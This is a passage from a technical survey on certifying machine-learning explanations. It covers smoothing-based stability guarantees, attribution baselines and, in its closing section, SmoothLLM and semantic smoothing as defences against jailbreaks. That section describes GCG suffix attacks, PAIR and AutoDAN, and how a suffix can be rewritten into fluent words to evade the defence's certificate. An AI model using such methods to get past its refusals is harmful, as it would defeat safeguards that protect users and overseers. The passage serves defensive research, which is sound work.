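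Xue and colleagues multiply by a mask rather than add noise, because added noise can reveal features that the explanation hides. A hidden feature has a mask value of zero. Adding noise makes that value slightly positive or negative, so part of the feature reaches the model.

Unlike the Gaussian vote, this certificate can be free of sampling error. The proof requires each feature to be kept with probability λ, but not independently of the others. One can therefore give every patch a fixed position on a circle, turn the circle by a random amount, and keep the patches that land in an arc covering a fraction λ of it. If there are 64 possible turns, running the base model on all 64 resulting masks gives the smoothed model's output exactly, so the guarantee needs no confidence level. This also takes far fewer runs than the 100,000 used to certify one photograph with Gaussian noise.

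Certificates of this kind are still uncommon. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes the tools for certifying predictions as mature but says that certification of explanations "barely exists".

### Small radii and lower accuracy

The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). To cover even one added feature, λ must be at most 1/2, so the base model must work from inputs with at least half of their features missing. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives the resulting accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on tweets sorted into four emotions. RoBERTa is a language model, trained here to classify text.

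| Retention rate λ | Largest possible radius | Patches kept from a 49-patch explanation, on average | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | No certificate | 49 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24.5 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 12.25 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

At λ = 0.25, the base model classifies the explanation using about 6 percent of the photograph, and the guarantee covers at most two extra patches. Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, at least for transformers. They trained their base models on masked inputs, which may account for some of the difference. ResNet50, a convolutional network, lost more accuracy.

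The certified radii in their experiments were small. According to a post on DebugML, the researchers' blog, with λ = 1/8 about 20 percent of 2,000 ImageNet photographs had a SHAP explanation that was consistent and certified for additions of at least 1 percent of the image. But the experiments divided each photograph into 64 patches, so 1 percent is less than one patch, and some of those certificates may not cover any addition.

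The true radii are probably larger. Xue and colleagues also ran an attack on 250 images, searching for additions that would change the answer, and the explanations often withstood additions of up to half of the input. A failed search doesn't prove that no such addition exists, but it suggests that the formula is conservative. The formula has to hold for every possible base model, including one that reverses its answer completely whenever a particular patch appears.

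### A rate instead of a guarantee

Jin and colleagues measure how often adding features leaves the answer unchanged, rather than requiring that it always does. They call this soft stability. Their stability rate at radius r, written τᵣ, is the probability that the answer stays the same when one adds a set of up to r features, chosen uniformly at random from all such sets. A rate of 1 is equivalent to hard stability.

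Explanations that look alike can have different stability rates. In an example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP select largely overlapping regions of one photograph, but the stability rate at radius 2 is 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's.

The stability certification algorithm estimates the rate directly. It draws N random additions, runs the model on each, and reports the share that leave the answer unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

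N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, N is 150. N does not depend on the size of the image or the model, but it grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks. An error of at most 0.01 would need 14,979 runs. The method requires no smoothing, so the result applies to the base model people use.

At a small radius, the rate mostly reflects the largest additions allowed, because there are far more large sets than small ones. With 147 unselected patches, there are 529,544 possible additions of up to three patches, counting the empty one, and 98 percent of them add exactly three. At large radii, a typical draw is well below the maximum size, because most subsets of 147 patches contain about half of them. At radius 100 it adds about 74 patches, and raising the radius further hardly changes the rate.

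The rate can hide a single harmful patch. Suppose one patch changes the answer when added alone, but adding any second patch changes it back. That is one failure in 148 cases at radius 1, and one in 529,544 at radius 3. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem by measuring the rate separately for additions of exactly one, two and so on up to r patches, and reporting the lowest.

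### Results on photographs and tweets

Jin and colleagues tested three image networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class. They also tested RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six tasks in TweetEval, a collection of tweet-classification tests. The features were patches of 16 × 16 pixels for photographs, 196 in each, and tokens (words or pieces of words) for tweets. Each explanation consisted of the top quarter of features.

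On the image networks, LIME and SHAP produced the most stable explanations. Integrated gradients and another gradient-based method did worse but still beat a random selection. The differences were much smaller on RoBERTa. The certified radii from multiplicative smoothing were all close to zero, so they hardly distinguished the methods.

Jin and colleagues also plot their rates alongside the older certificates and conclude that their algorithm certifies more. In the draft, they report radii up to a hundred times larger for the Vision Transformer. But the two sets of curves measure different things. For multiplicative smoothing, the curve shows the share of photographs for which no addition within the radius can change the smoothed model's answer, while for soft stability it shows the average share of additions that leave the base model's answer unchanged. If every photograph had one harmful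 patch out of 147, the soft curve would be at 99.3 percent at radius 1, and a curve showing the share of hard-stable photographs would be at zero.

Averaging over photographs also hides differences between them. A mean rate of 95 percent could come from 95 percent on every photograph, or from perfect stability on nineteen in twenty and complete failure on the other. The spread across photographs would be more useful than the mean.

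A stability rate also applies only to one particular set of features, and that set may change between runs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that many attribution methods are unstable because they rely on random sampling. A second run of SHAP on the same photograph can therefore select different patches, with a different stability rate. Goldwasser and Hooker provide statistical tests for whether the top-ranked features are the right ones.

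### One harmful patch among 147

Jin and colleagues offer a second test, which they present as a way to certify hard stability by sampling. It requires every sampled addition to leave the answer unchanged, and it needs only

N ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε)

runs. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is 29, compared with 185 to estimate the rate at the same settings.

Suppose a photograph has 196 patches, an explanation selects 49 of them, and exactly one of the other 147 changes the prediction when added. At radius 1 there are 148 equally likely cases, because adding nothing also counts. The stability rate is 147/148, or 99.3 percent, but the explanation is not hard stable. The probability that N samples all miss that patch is (147/148)ᴺ.

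| Samples | Where the number comes from | Chance of missing the harmful patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | "Hard" test with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | 82% |
| 150 | Both tests in the published experiments | 36% |
| 185 | Rate to within 0.1, δ = 0.05 | 29% |
| 442 | Enough to detect a rate of 147/148 with 95% confidence | 5% |

Both tests work as intended. A clean run of 185 gives an estimated rate of 100 percent, only 0.7 points above the true rate. For the "hard" test, the proof shows that if more than a share ε of the additions change the answer, a clean run has a probability of at most δ. A clean run of 29 therefore gives 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the additions are harmless, which still allows up to 14 harmful patches out of 147.

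The test puts a lower limit on the stability rate, and that limit is always below 1, so "hard" does not mean that no single patch can change the answer. The 95 percent describes how rarely the test would pass an explanation whose rate is below 90 percent, not the probability that an explanation which passed is a good one. Jin and colleagues write that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial", and their conference poster lists hard stability as certifiable only for smoothed classifiers, which fits poorly with the name of the test.

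In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues use a better label for this general type of guarantee, calling it a probabilistic relaxation of robustness. Cullen and colleagues' concern about the word "guaranteed" applies equally to "hard".

Sampling can support a guarantee against every change only if a theorem connects the samples to the changes nobody sampled. Anani and colleagues have such a theorem for their circuits, because randomly deleting examples limits how far any permitted edit can move a vote. The base model in the "hard" test has no such limit, so even if the other 146 patches are all harmless, that gives no information about the last one.

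At radius 1, running the model once with each of the 147 patches added shows with certainty whether any addition is harmful, and it takes fewer runs than the 150 samples in the published experiments. Xue and colleagues checked every such addition when they compared ways of training and smoothing a model. At radius 3, a full check takes about 530,000 runs. Sampling enough to detect a single harmful addition with 95 percent confidence would take three times as many, because random draws repeat themselves. Sampling saves computation only when it is enough to estimate the rate of harmful additions.

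### Why mild smoothing can help

Multiplicative smoothing gives no certificate when the retention rate is above one half. Jin and colleagues found that such mild smoothing often raises the stability rate anyway, and they offer a theorem to explain why.

The theorem applies to a single score between 0 and 1. The answer counts as unchanged if the score moves by no more than γ, the distance to the decision boundary. Any such score is a sum of weights, one for each group of features, and a group's weight is included only when all its features are present. For a score that is 1 when two features appear together and 0 otherwise, the pair has weight 1 and each feature alone has weight 0. Random masking leaves a group of k features intact with probability λᵏ, so smoothing multiplies the group's weight by λᵏ. At λ = 0.8, a single feature's weight shrinks to 80 percent of its original value, a pair's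 to 64 percent, and a group of five's to 33 percent.

The sizes of these weights give an upper limit, Q, on the average change in the score when one adds random features. The change can exceed γ in at most a share Q/γ of cases, so the stability rate is at least 1 − Q/γ. Smoothing multiplies the size of every weight by λ or less, which raises the guaranteed rate to 1 − λQ/γ. If Q/γ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8, the guaranteed rate rises from 60 to 68 percent.

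The published proof has a gap because its formula for Q includes only groups made up entirely of new features. Adding a feature can also complete a group that is already partly in the explanation. In the two-feature example, if the explanation contains one feature, adding the other raises the score from 0 to 1, but the formula gives Q = 0, which would imply perfect stability. Including groups that mix old and new features in Q fixes the proof, because smoothing shrinks their weights too, but the larger Q makes the limit weaker.

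Even the repaired theorem does not show that smoothing makes a model more stable. Smoothing raises a lower limit on the rate, as the DebugML post acknowledges, but the rate itself may not rise. The theorem also keeps γ fixed, although smoothing can move the score closer to the boundary. Suppose a model answers "yes" above 0.5, the selected features together add 0.8 to the score, and one further patch subtracts 0.1. Adding the patch gives 0.7, so the answer stays "yes". With λ = 0.7, the smoothed score is 0.56 before the addition and 0.49 after it, so the smoothed model's answer changes.

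Smoothing usually helped in the experiments. Jin and colleagues used 200 photographs and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, and averaged over 32 masks. The gains were largest for the two convolutional networks, and RoBERTa gained more than the Vision Transformer. They note that more smoothing does not always bring more improvement. The explanations were random selections of a quarter of the features, so the results reflect the networks' general sensitivity to added features and may not apply to sets chosen by LIME or SHAP. The improved rate is also for the smoothed model, not the base model.

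### Random additions and chosen ones

A low stability rate is informative for any purpose. In the DebugML example, 63 percent of small random additions to LIME's set of features change the answer, so the selected features are clearly not enough to determine it. The rate is also a sensible way to compare attribution methods over thousands of images, where no one is trying to make a particular explanation fail and a few rare failures would not change the ranking.

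A high rate is harder to use, because people rarely reveal features at random. A radiologist who wants more context looks at the tissue next to the highlighted area, while the algorithm scatters its extra patches over the whole scan. Even without an attacker, sampling the additions that users are likely to make, such as blocks of neighbouring patches, would be better.

The worst addition matters when someone can choose which features to show, or when one feature may be a shortcut. Xue and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray in which one extra patch raised the predicted probability of pneumonia from 30 to 50 percent. If that patch contained a hospital's label rather than lung tissue, its effect would be the most important thing to know about the model. But because it is one of 48 unselected patches, it would lower the stability rate at radius 1 by only about two percentage points.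 An auditor should therefore ask for the list of single patches that change the answer, which a full check at radius 1 provides, and then use attacks to search for harmful pairs and triples. If a proof is required, multiplicative smoothing can provide one for additions of one or two patches, but only if the smoothed model, which is less accurate, makes the decisions.

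## Attributions averaged over several baselines

The stability tests above hide a feature by setting it to zero, which assumes that zero means "absent", but zero can also be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor substitute for "unknown". Most models cannot run with a value missing, so an attribution method has to substitute some baseline value. One remedy is to average the attributions from many baselines.

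### Integrated gradients

The best-known method with an explicit baseline is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They wanted to fix a weakness of the raw gradient. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the score is not zero. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

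IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A sum over 20 to 300 points on the line usually comes within 5 percent of the integral.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the model scores near zero, such as a black image for object recognition.

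Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, whatever its effect on the model. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution for the prediction "killer whale". Sturmfels and colleagues show that every single-colour baseline has this problem for its own colour. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids it but favours fine detail, since smooth areas hardly change when blurred. The dataset average may be a state that never occurs, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns. Sarpong and Commey add that the line from an all-zero baseline can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

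The choice of baseline has a large effect on measured quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a test that adds and removes the top-ranked pixels and records how the network's output changes. When only the baseline was changed, the score rose from 0.156 with all zeros to 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

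### Baselines drawn from data

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) replaced the single baseline with random training examples, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Their method, expected gradients, is

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

where x′ is a random training example and α a random number between 0 and 1. Each draw takes one gradient computation. The attributions now add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baselines. (If the baselines are noisy copies of the input instead, the method closely resembles SmoothGrad.)

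SHAP also averages over data. It uses Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. One switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. KernelSHAP, a popular version, takes the baseline values from a background sample, usually drawn from the training data.

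Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that this is the same as computing Shapley values for each background example separately and averaging them. Both methods therefore return an average of single-baseline explanations, and anyone with access to the model can examine the individual explanations.

The two methods can still disagree when they use the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂.

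### An average that no baseline supports

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), the line from the baseline to the input consists of the points (α, α). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and averages 0.5, so x₁ gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does x₂. With baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not change and gets 0, while x₂ gets 1. With baseline (0, 1), the result is reversed. The Shapley values equal these attributions for each of the three baselines.

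| Baseline sample | Mean for x₁ | Mean for x₂ | Standard deviation across baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 copies of (1, 0) and 50 of (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first sample, every baseline gives the features equal credit. In the second, each baseline gives all the credit to one feature. The mean attributions are the same in both samples, but the standard deviation shows whether the baselines agree.

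The disagreement arises because each feature matters only in combination with the other, and it does not mean that the model is unstable. Baseline (1, 0) measures what x₂ adds when x₁ is already present, and baseline (0, 1) measures what x₁ adds when x₂ is already present. Averaging the baselines instead of the attributions would give another answer, because the output at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is already 0.25. That leaves 0.75 to divide, so each feature gets 0.375.

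Two common checks fail to detect the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend confirming that the attributions add up to the right total. In the second sample, a single draw of expected gradients passes this check because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both add up to 1, yet each feature's value is 0.5 away from the expected attribution. The other check is whether the confidence interval is narrow. With 10,000 baselines split evenly, the standard error is 0.005, so the interval is narrow even though it surrounds a value that no baseline produces. Adding more baselines would narrow it further without reducing the standard deviation of 0.5.

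Measuring disagreement between baselines requires a complete attribution for each one, calculated along the whole line. Expected gradients uses one random point on each line, so its individual terms vary even when every baseline is the same. With baseline (0, 0), for example, the term for x₁ is α, which has a standard deviation of 0.29. At 20 to 300 gradients per line, complete attributions for 100 baselines take 2,000 to 30,000 gradients.

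The same thing happens with real data. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. Averaged over the data, the attribution to the hour of the day was only 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. But for more than 60 percent of the baselines, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature. Some baselines came from busier hours and others from quieter ones, so the hour's positive and negative attributions mostly cancelled in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the variance before relying on the mean.

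They also group baselines that give similar attributions and report the mean for each group. In one example, a person had an unexpectedly low predicted chance of earning more than $50,000. Capital gains had a mean attribution of −0.03 over all baselines, but −0.70 over a group with 4.4 percent of them, because the people in that group had large capital gains and this person had none. Another group, with 55 percent of the baselines, resembled this person so closely that all its attributions were near zero, which pulled the overall mean toward zero.

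### Common values get less credit

Averaging over baselines drawn from the data reduces the blind spot but does not remove it. Each baseline that shares a feature's value contributes zero to that feature's attribution, so a value common in the sample gets little credit.

Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a moving company whose hiring model recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the model is the product function again. Of the applicants, 10 percent are women who are not good lifters, 40 percent are men who are not, and 50 percent are men who are. When a recommended man is compared with someone in the first group, the two features share the credit equally. Compared with the second group, lifting gets all the credit, and compared with the third, neither feature gets any. Averaged over all applicants, being male gets 0.1 × 0.5 =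 0.05, and lifting gets 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45.

The model treats the two conditions identically, and if all four combinations were equally common, each feature would get 0.375. Being male gets so little credit because 90 percent of the applicants in the sample are men. Someone checking the model for discrimination could easily find 0.05 reassuring, although the model rejects every woman.

### How many baselines are enough

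One guarantee for these averages is that they converge to the expected attribution as the sample grows. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) give a sample size for the model's average output with some features hidden, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. If the output always lies between −B and B, Hoeffding's inequality, which also set the sample size for stability rates, gives the number of background examples needed, with ε and δ as before:

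2B² ln(2/δ)/ε²

The same inequality applies to one feature's Shapley value. If the output is a probability, each single-baseline value lies between −1 and 1, so B is 1. An error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence requires 738 background examples. With only 100 examples, the error bound is 0.27 at the same confidence. Integrated gradients has no such fixed range. If a probability depends steeply on the difference between two features, one feature can get an attribution of 50 and the other −50, so the inequality does not apply without a limit on the gradient.

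These are worst-case figures, but samples of 100 can be too small in practice. In the bicycle example, averaging over 100 baselines gave the hour an attribution of −10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −36 to 15. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across baselines. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

SHAP's documentation nevertheless describes 100 random examples as adequate, according to Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022). They tested this advice in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They trained a small network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients, then drew 100 different background samples of each size and compared the results. The last two columns below are averages over pairs of samples, and both would be 1 if the rankings never changed.

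| Background examples | Variance of the attribution to age, summed over patients | Same variables in each quarter of the ranking | Same order within each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.3 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

The rankings of the most and least important variables were more stable than those of the variables in the middle. Yuan and colleagues advise using as large a sample as is practical, since computing time grows only in proportion to sample size. A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct for drawing from the wrong population.

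### How far attributions can move

Lin, Covert and Lee also prove limits on how much an explanation changes when the input changes. Their results cover methods that hide features and compare the outputs, including SHAP and RISE, but not integrated or expected gradients. They assume that the model is Lipschitz everywhere, with constant L. If the explanation covers d features, a change of length r moves the list of Shapley values by at most

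2√d × L × r

in ℓ2 norm. For RISE the factor is √d instead of 2√d. If the method hides groups of features, such as image patches, d is the number of groups.

The limit is the same for a single baseline and for an average over a background sample, so averaging does not improve the proven stability. The proof works for any replacement values that do not depend on the input, so it also covers a finite background sample, as long as the same sample is used for both inputs. Drawing a new sample for each input adds sampling error.

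Unlike the certificates from smoothing, this result applies to the base model, but L can be very large for a deep network and is hard to compute. A smoothed probability has a known L of 0.40/σ. With σ = 0.5 and 196 patches, a change of length 0.1 could move the attributions by up to 2.24. If two explanations have no negative scores and each sums to at most 1, they are at most 1.41 apart, so the limit here does not rule out a completely different explanation. Lin, Covert and Lee acknowledge that their bounds are conservative.

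In the experiments, networks trained to keep their parameters small had steadier attributions, as the theory suggests. However, the changes to the inputs were random, so the experiments do not show how steady the attributions would be if an attacker chose the changes.

A second theorem shows that if two models differ by at most e on every input, their Shapley values differ by at most 2√d × e. The models must be this close even on unrealistic inputs, because replacing some features with values from another example can create combinations that never occur in the data. Lin, Covert and Lee compare two models that use different features whose values are always equal in the data. The models agree on every realistic input, but their attributions can differ greatly.

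Another version of SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations by drawing the hidden features from examples that match the visible ones. It gives these two models the same attributions, and in general two models' attributions can differ only if the models differ on realistic inputs. However, it has a weaker limit on how much attributions can change when the input changes, with L + 2BM in place of L. M measures how fast the distribution of the hidden features changes with the visible ones, and it may be infinite.

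This version can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that uses only whether the applicant is male. For a man who lifts well, this version attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting well, because the two are correlated among applicants. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses should prefer the ordinary background sample, even though it creates unrealistic combinations of features.

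### Averaged and single baselines compared

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, by 0.1 to 7 percent. They report a 0.00007 probability of this happening by chance, but that calculation treats the measures as independent. All 18 used similar data and related tests, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 18 independent measures.

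Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's score fell. Averages over training images or uniform noise did better than most other baselines. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline scores better when it resembles the test's method of removing pixels. When they instead removed a box around the attribution map's centre of mass, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise. They did not conclude which baseline is best. They also found that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients to converge, though they used 500 for every method.

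Averaging can introduce errors. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. The method's intermediate images are also unrealistic, since an image halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

### Choosing the baselines

Much recent work selects baselines more carefully instead of adding more. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one method that builds a set of baselines to approximate Shapley values. It also describes a particle physics study in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* changes the path from the baseline to the input. Its method scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with the three baselines, while integrated gradients scored between 0.156 and 0.304.

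No technical improvement can settle what the explanation should compare the input with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP values as explaining why the output differs from the average output, and notes that there may be no input that produces that average. Even a linear model has no single correct answer, because a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates that the same input gets very different SHAP values with a background of zeros than with a background of 100 random points between 0 and 10.

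Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who needs the explanation should choose baselines that fit their question. In one of their examples, a model rejected a high-income borrower for a loan. Compared with all applications, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total difference of about 0.23. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know how they differ from accepted applicants.

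Whoever picks the baseline sample can influence the averaged result. An auditor should therefore choose the sample or, failing that, see all of it, along with the attributions for each baseline. The spread of the attributions alone is not enough, because nearly identical baselines will give similar attributions.

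## SmoothLLM: a vote over randomly altered prompts

A vote like the one that protects image classifiers is also used to defend language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks add a string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of the request. The best-known attack of this kind, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix and usually finds gibberish. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SmoothLLM* that these suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1 percent.

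### From altered copies to one answer

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, often ten, and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each copy, typically 5 or 10 percent. It can swap scattered characters for random ones, overwrite one continuous patch, or insert extra characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defence does not detect whether there is a suffix or where it is. The language model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote, counting a tie as safe, and returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the result.

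The base model here is the language model run once on the original prompt, and the smoothed model is the whole procedure, including the judge. If most copies produce a harmful answer, the smoothed model returns one too.

In the GCG experiments, the judge searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every other answer as a jailbreak. The majority vote on an ordinary question is therefore also "jailbreak", and the user receives a normal answer to a misspelt version of it. When many characters had changed, the models often replied that the question was a jumble of words, and the judge wrongly counted that reply as a successful attack.

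### The original results and their cost

Robey and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Vicuna and 51 percent of requests to Llama 2. With two copies and 10 percent of characters swapped, those rates fell to 13.9 and 3.1 percent. With swaps and more than six copies, both fell below 1 percent. The headline charts somewhat favour the defence, because they show the results for each model's best combination of number of copies and percentage of characters altered.

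The defence helped less against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent, persuasive prose. With ten copies and 5 percent of characters changed, PAIR's success rate fell from 82 to 47 percent on Vicuna and from 50 to 25 percent on GPT-4.

SmoothLLM has the model generate N answers instead of one. That is far fewer than the 100,000 runs used for an image certificate or the about 256,000 queries GCG needs to find one suffix.

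The drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks is more serious. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5 percent of characters in patches and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. On OpenBookQA, where questions have four options and guessing gives 25 percent, Llama 2 fell from 33.8 percent to between 22.8 and 28.6 percent, so it lost most or all of its small advantage over guessing. Robey and colleagues nevertheless describe the defended and undefended scores on this test as particularly close.

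Later studies found larger losses in instruction following. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran SmoothLLM on Vicuna with ten copies and 10 percent of characters swapped. The share of prompts on which Vicuna followed every instruction fell from 47 to 24 percent, while PAIR's success rate fell only from 84.1 to 65.8 percent. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Qwen2.5-7B, which already refused most of GCG's prompts. SmoothLLM lowered GCG's success rate only from 19.4 to 12.0 percent, but it cut instruction-following accuracy from 61.6 to 31.3 percent.

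Robey and colleagues suggest a remedy in which the vote decides only whether to answer, and the user gets the answer to the unaltered prompt. They report that this restores instruction-following to its undefended level. However, their description seems to have the rule backwards. It returns the answer to the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, but if the attack works on the original prompt, that answer is harmful. This rule cannot produce the low attack success rates they report, so their program probably does something else. Lin, Niu and colleagues state a workable version, which returns the answer to the original prompt only if the model answered most of the altered copies, and otherwise returns one of the refusals.

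### Rewriting the prompt instead of scrambling it

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) addresses the loss of usefulness by changing the kind of alteration. Its method keeps the same vote but asks the language model to rewrite each copy of the prompt in a way that should preserve its meaning, for example by correcting the spelling, summarising, paraphrasing or translating. A small trained network chooses the rewrites for each prompt, and it tends to pick summaries for suspicious prompts and light corrections for ordinary ones.

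The table gives their results for Vicuna. AutoDAN is an attack that automatically refines hand-written jailbreaks.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instruction-following accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Rewrites chosen at random | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
| Rewrites chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

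Most of the improvement comes from the network. It trained on GCG, PAIR and instruction-following prompts from the same sources as the test prompts, which may have helped it in those columns. It also beat random choice on AutoDAN, which was not in its training data. Each success rate comes from only 50 requests, so the 20 percent for PAIR has an uncertainty range of roughly 11 to 33 percent.

Semantic smoothing has no certificate. It also takes more compute, because the model must rewrite each copy of the prompt before answering it.

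Ji and colleagues also found that the gibberish in GCG prompts can carry meaning. When Vicuna paraphrased such prompts, the suffix often became a readable instruction, such as to answer in a humorous tone. People shown one of the model's answers and two paraphrased prompts picked the right prompt 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. SmoothLLM's certificate relies on the attack needing an exact string of characters, which an attacker can avoid by expressing the same instruction in fluent words.

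### The certificate and its decisive assumption

Robey and colleagues calculate the probability that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer. They assume the suffix is k-unstable, meaning the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix differ from the original.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and each copy gets M swaps in random positions. The probability that exactly i of the swaps land in the suffix is

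C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives α, the probability that a single copy is safe, apart from a small correction because a random replacement is sometimes the same character as before. The probability that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer is then the probability that at least half of N independent copies are safe:

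Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 to N

The published formula has C(M, i) where C(s, i) should be. For the paper's prompts with 10 percent of characters swapped, the published formula's probabilities would add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. The error is probably only in the text, because the paper's conclusions fit the correct formula.

The correct formula gives the following results for a prompt of 168 characters with a 96-character suffix, the average lengths for Llama 2.

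| Changes that break the attack (k) | One copy safe, 5% swapped | Ten votes, 5% swapped | One copy safe, 10% swapped | Ten votes, 10% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% | 99.2% | Over 99.99% |
| 8 | 0.9% | Almost 0% | 79% | 99.3% |

When SmoothLLM swaps 5 percent of characters, the protection ranges from nearly perfect to nearly zero depending on k. The defender chooses N and q, but k is a property of the attack, and the defender doesn't know its value for a new attack.

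The Gaussian vote for images has a much stronger basis, because its theorem assumes only a limit on the attack's size. SmoothLLM's certificate does not cover attacks that still work after k changes. Some certificates for language models assume only a limit on the number of edits, for example in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026).

### Success fades gradually

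Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really fail once k characters change. They generated GCG and PAIR prompts for 500 harmful requests, altered increasing numbers of characters in the suffix, and measured how often the attacks on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna still worked. If the suffixes were k-unstable with similar values of k, the success rate would drop abruptly to zero. Instead it declined gradually and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted the curve

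success rate = 0.292 × exp(−0.376i) + 0.013

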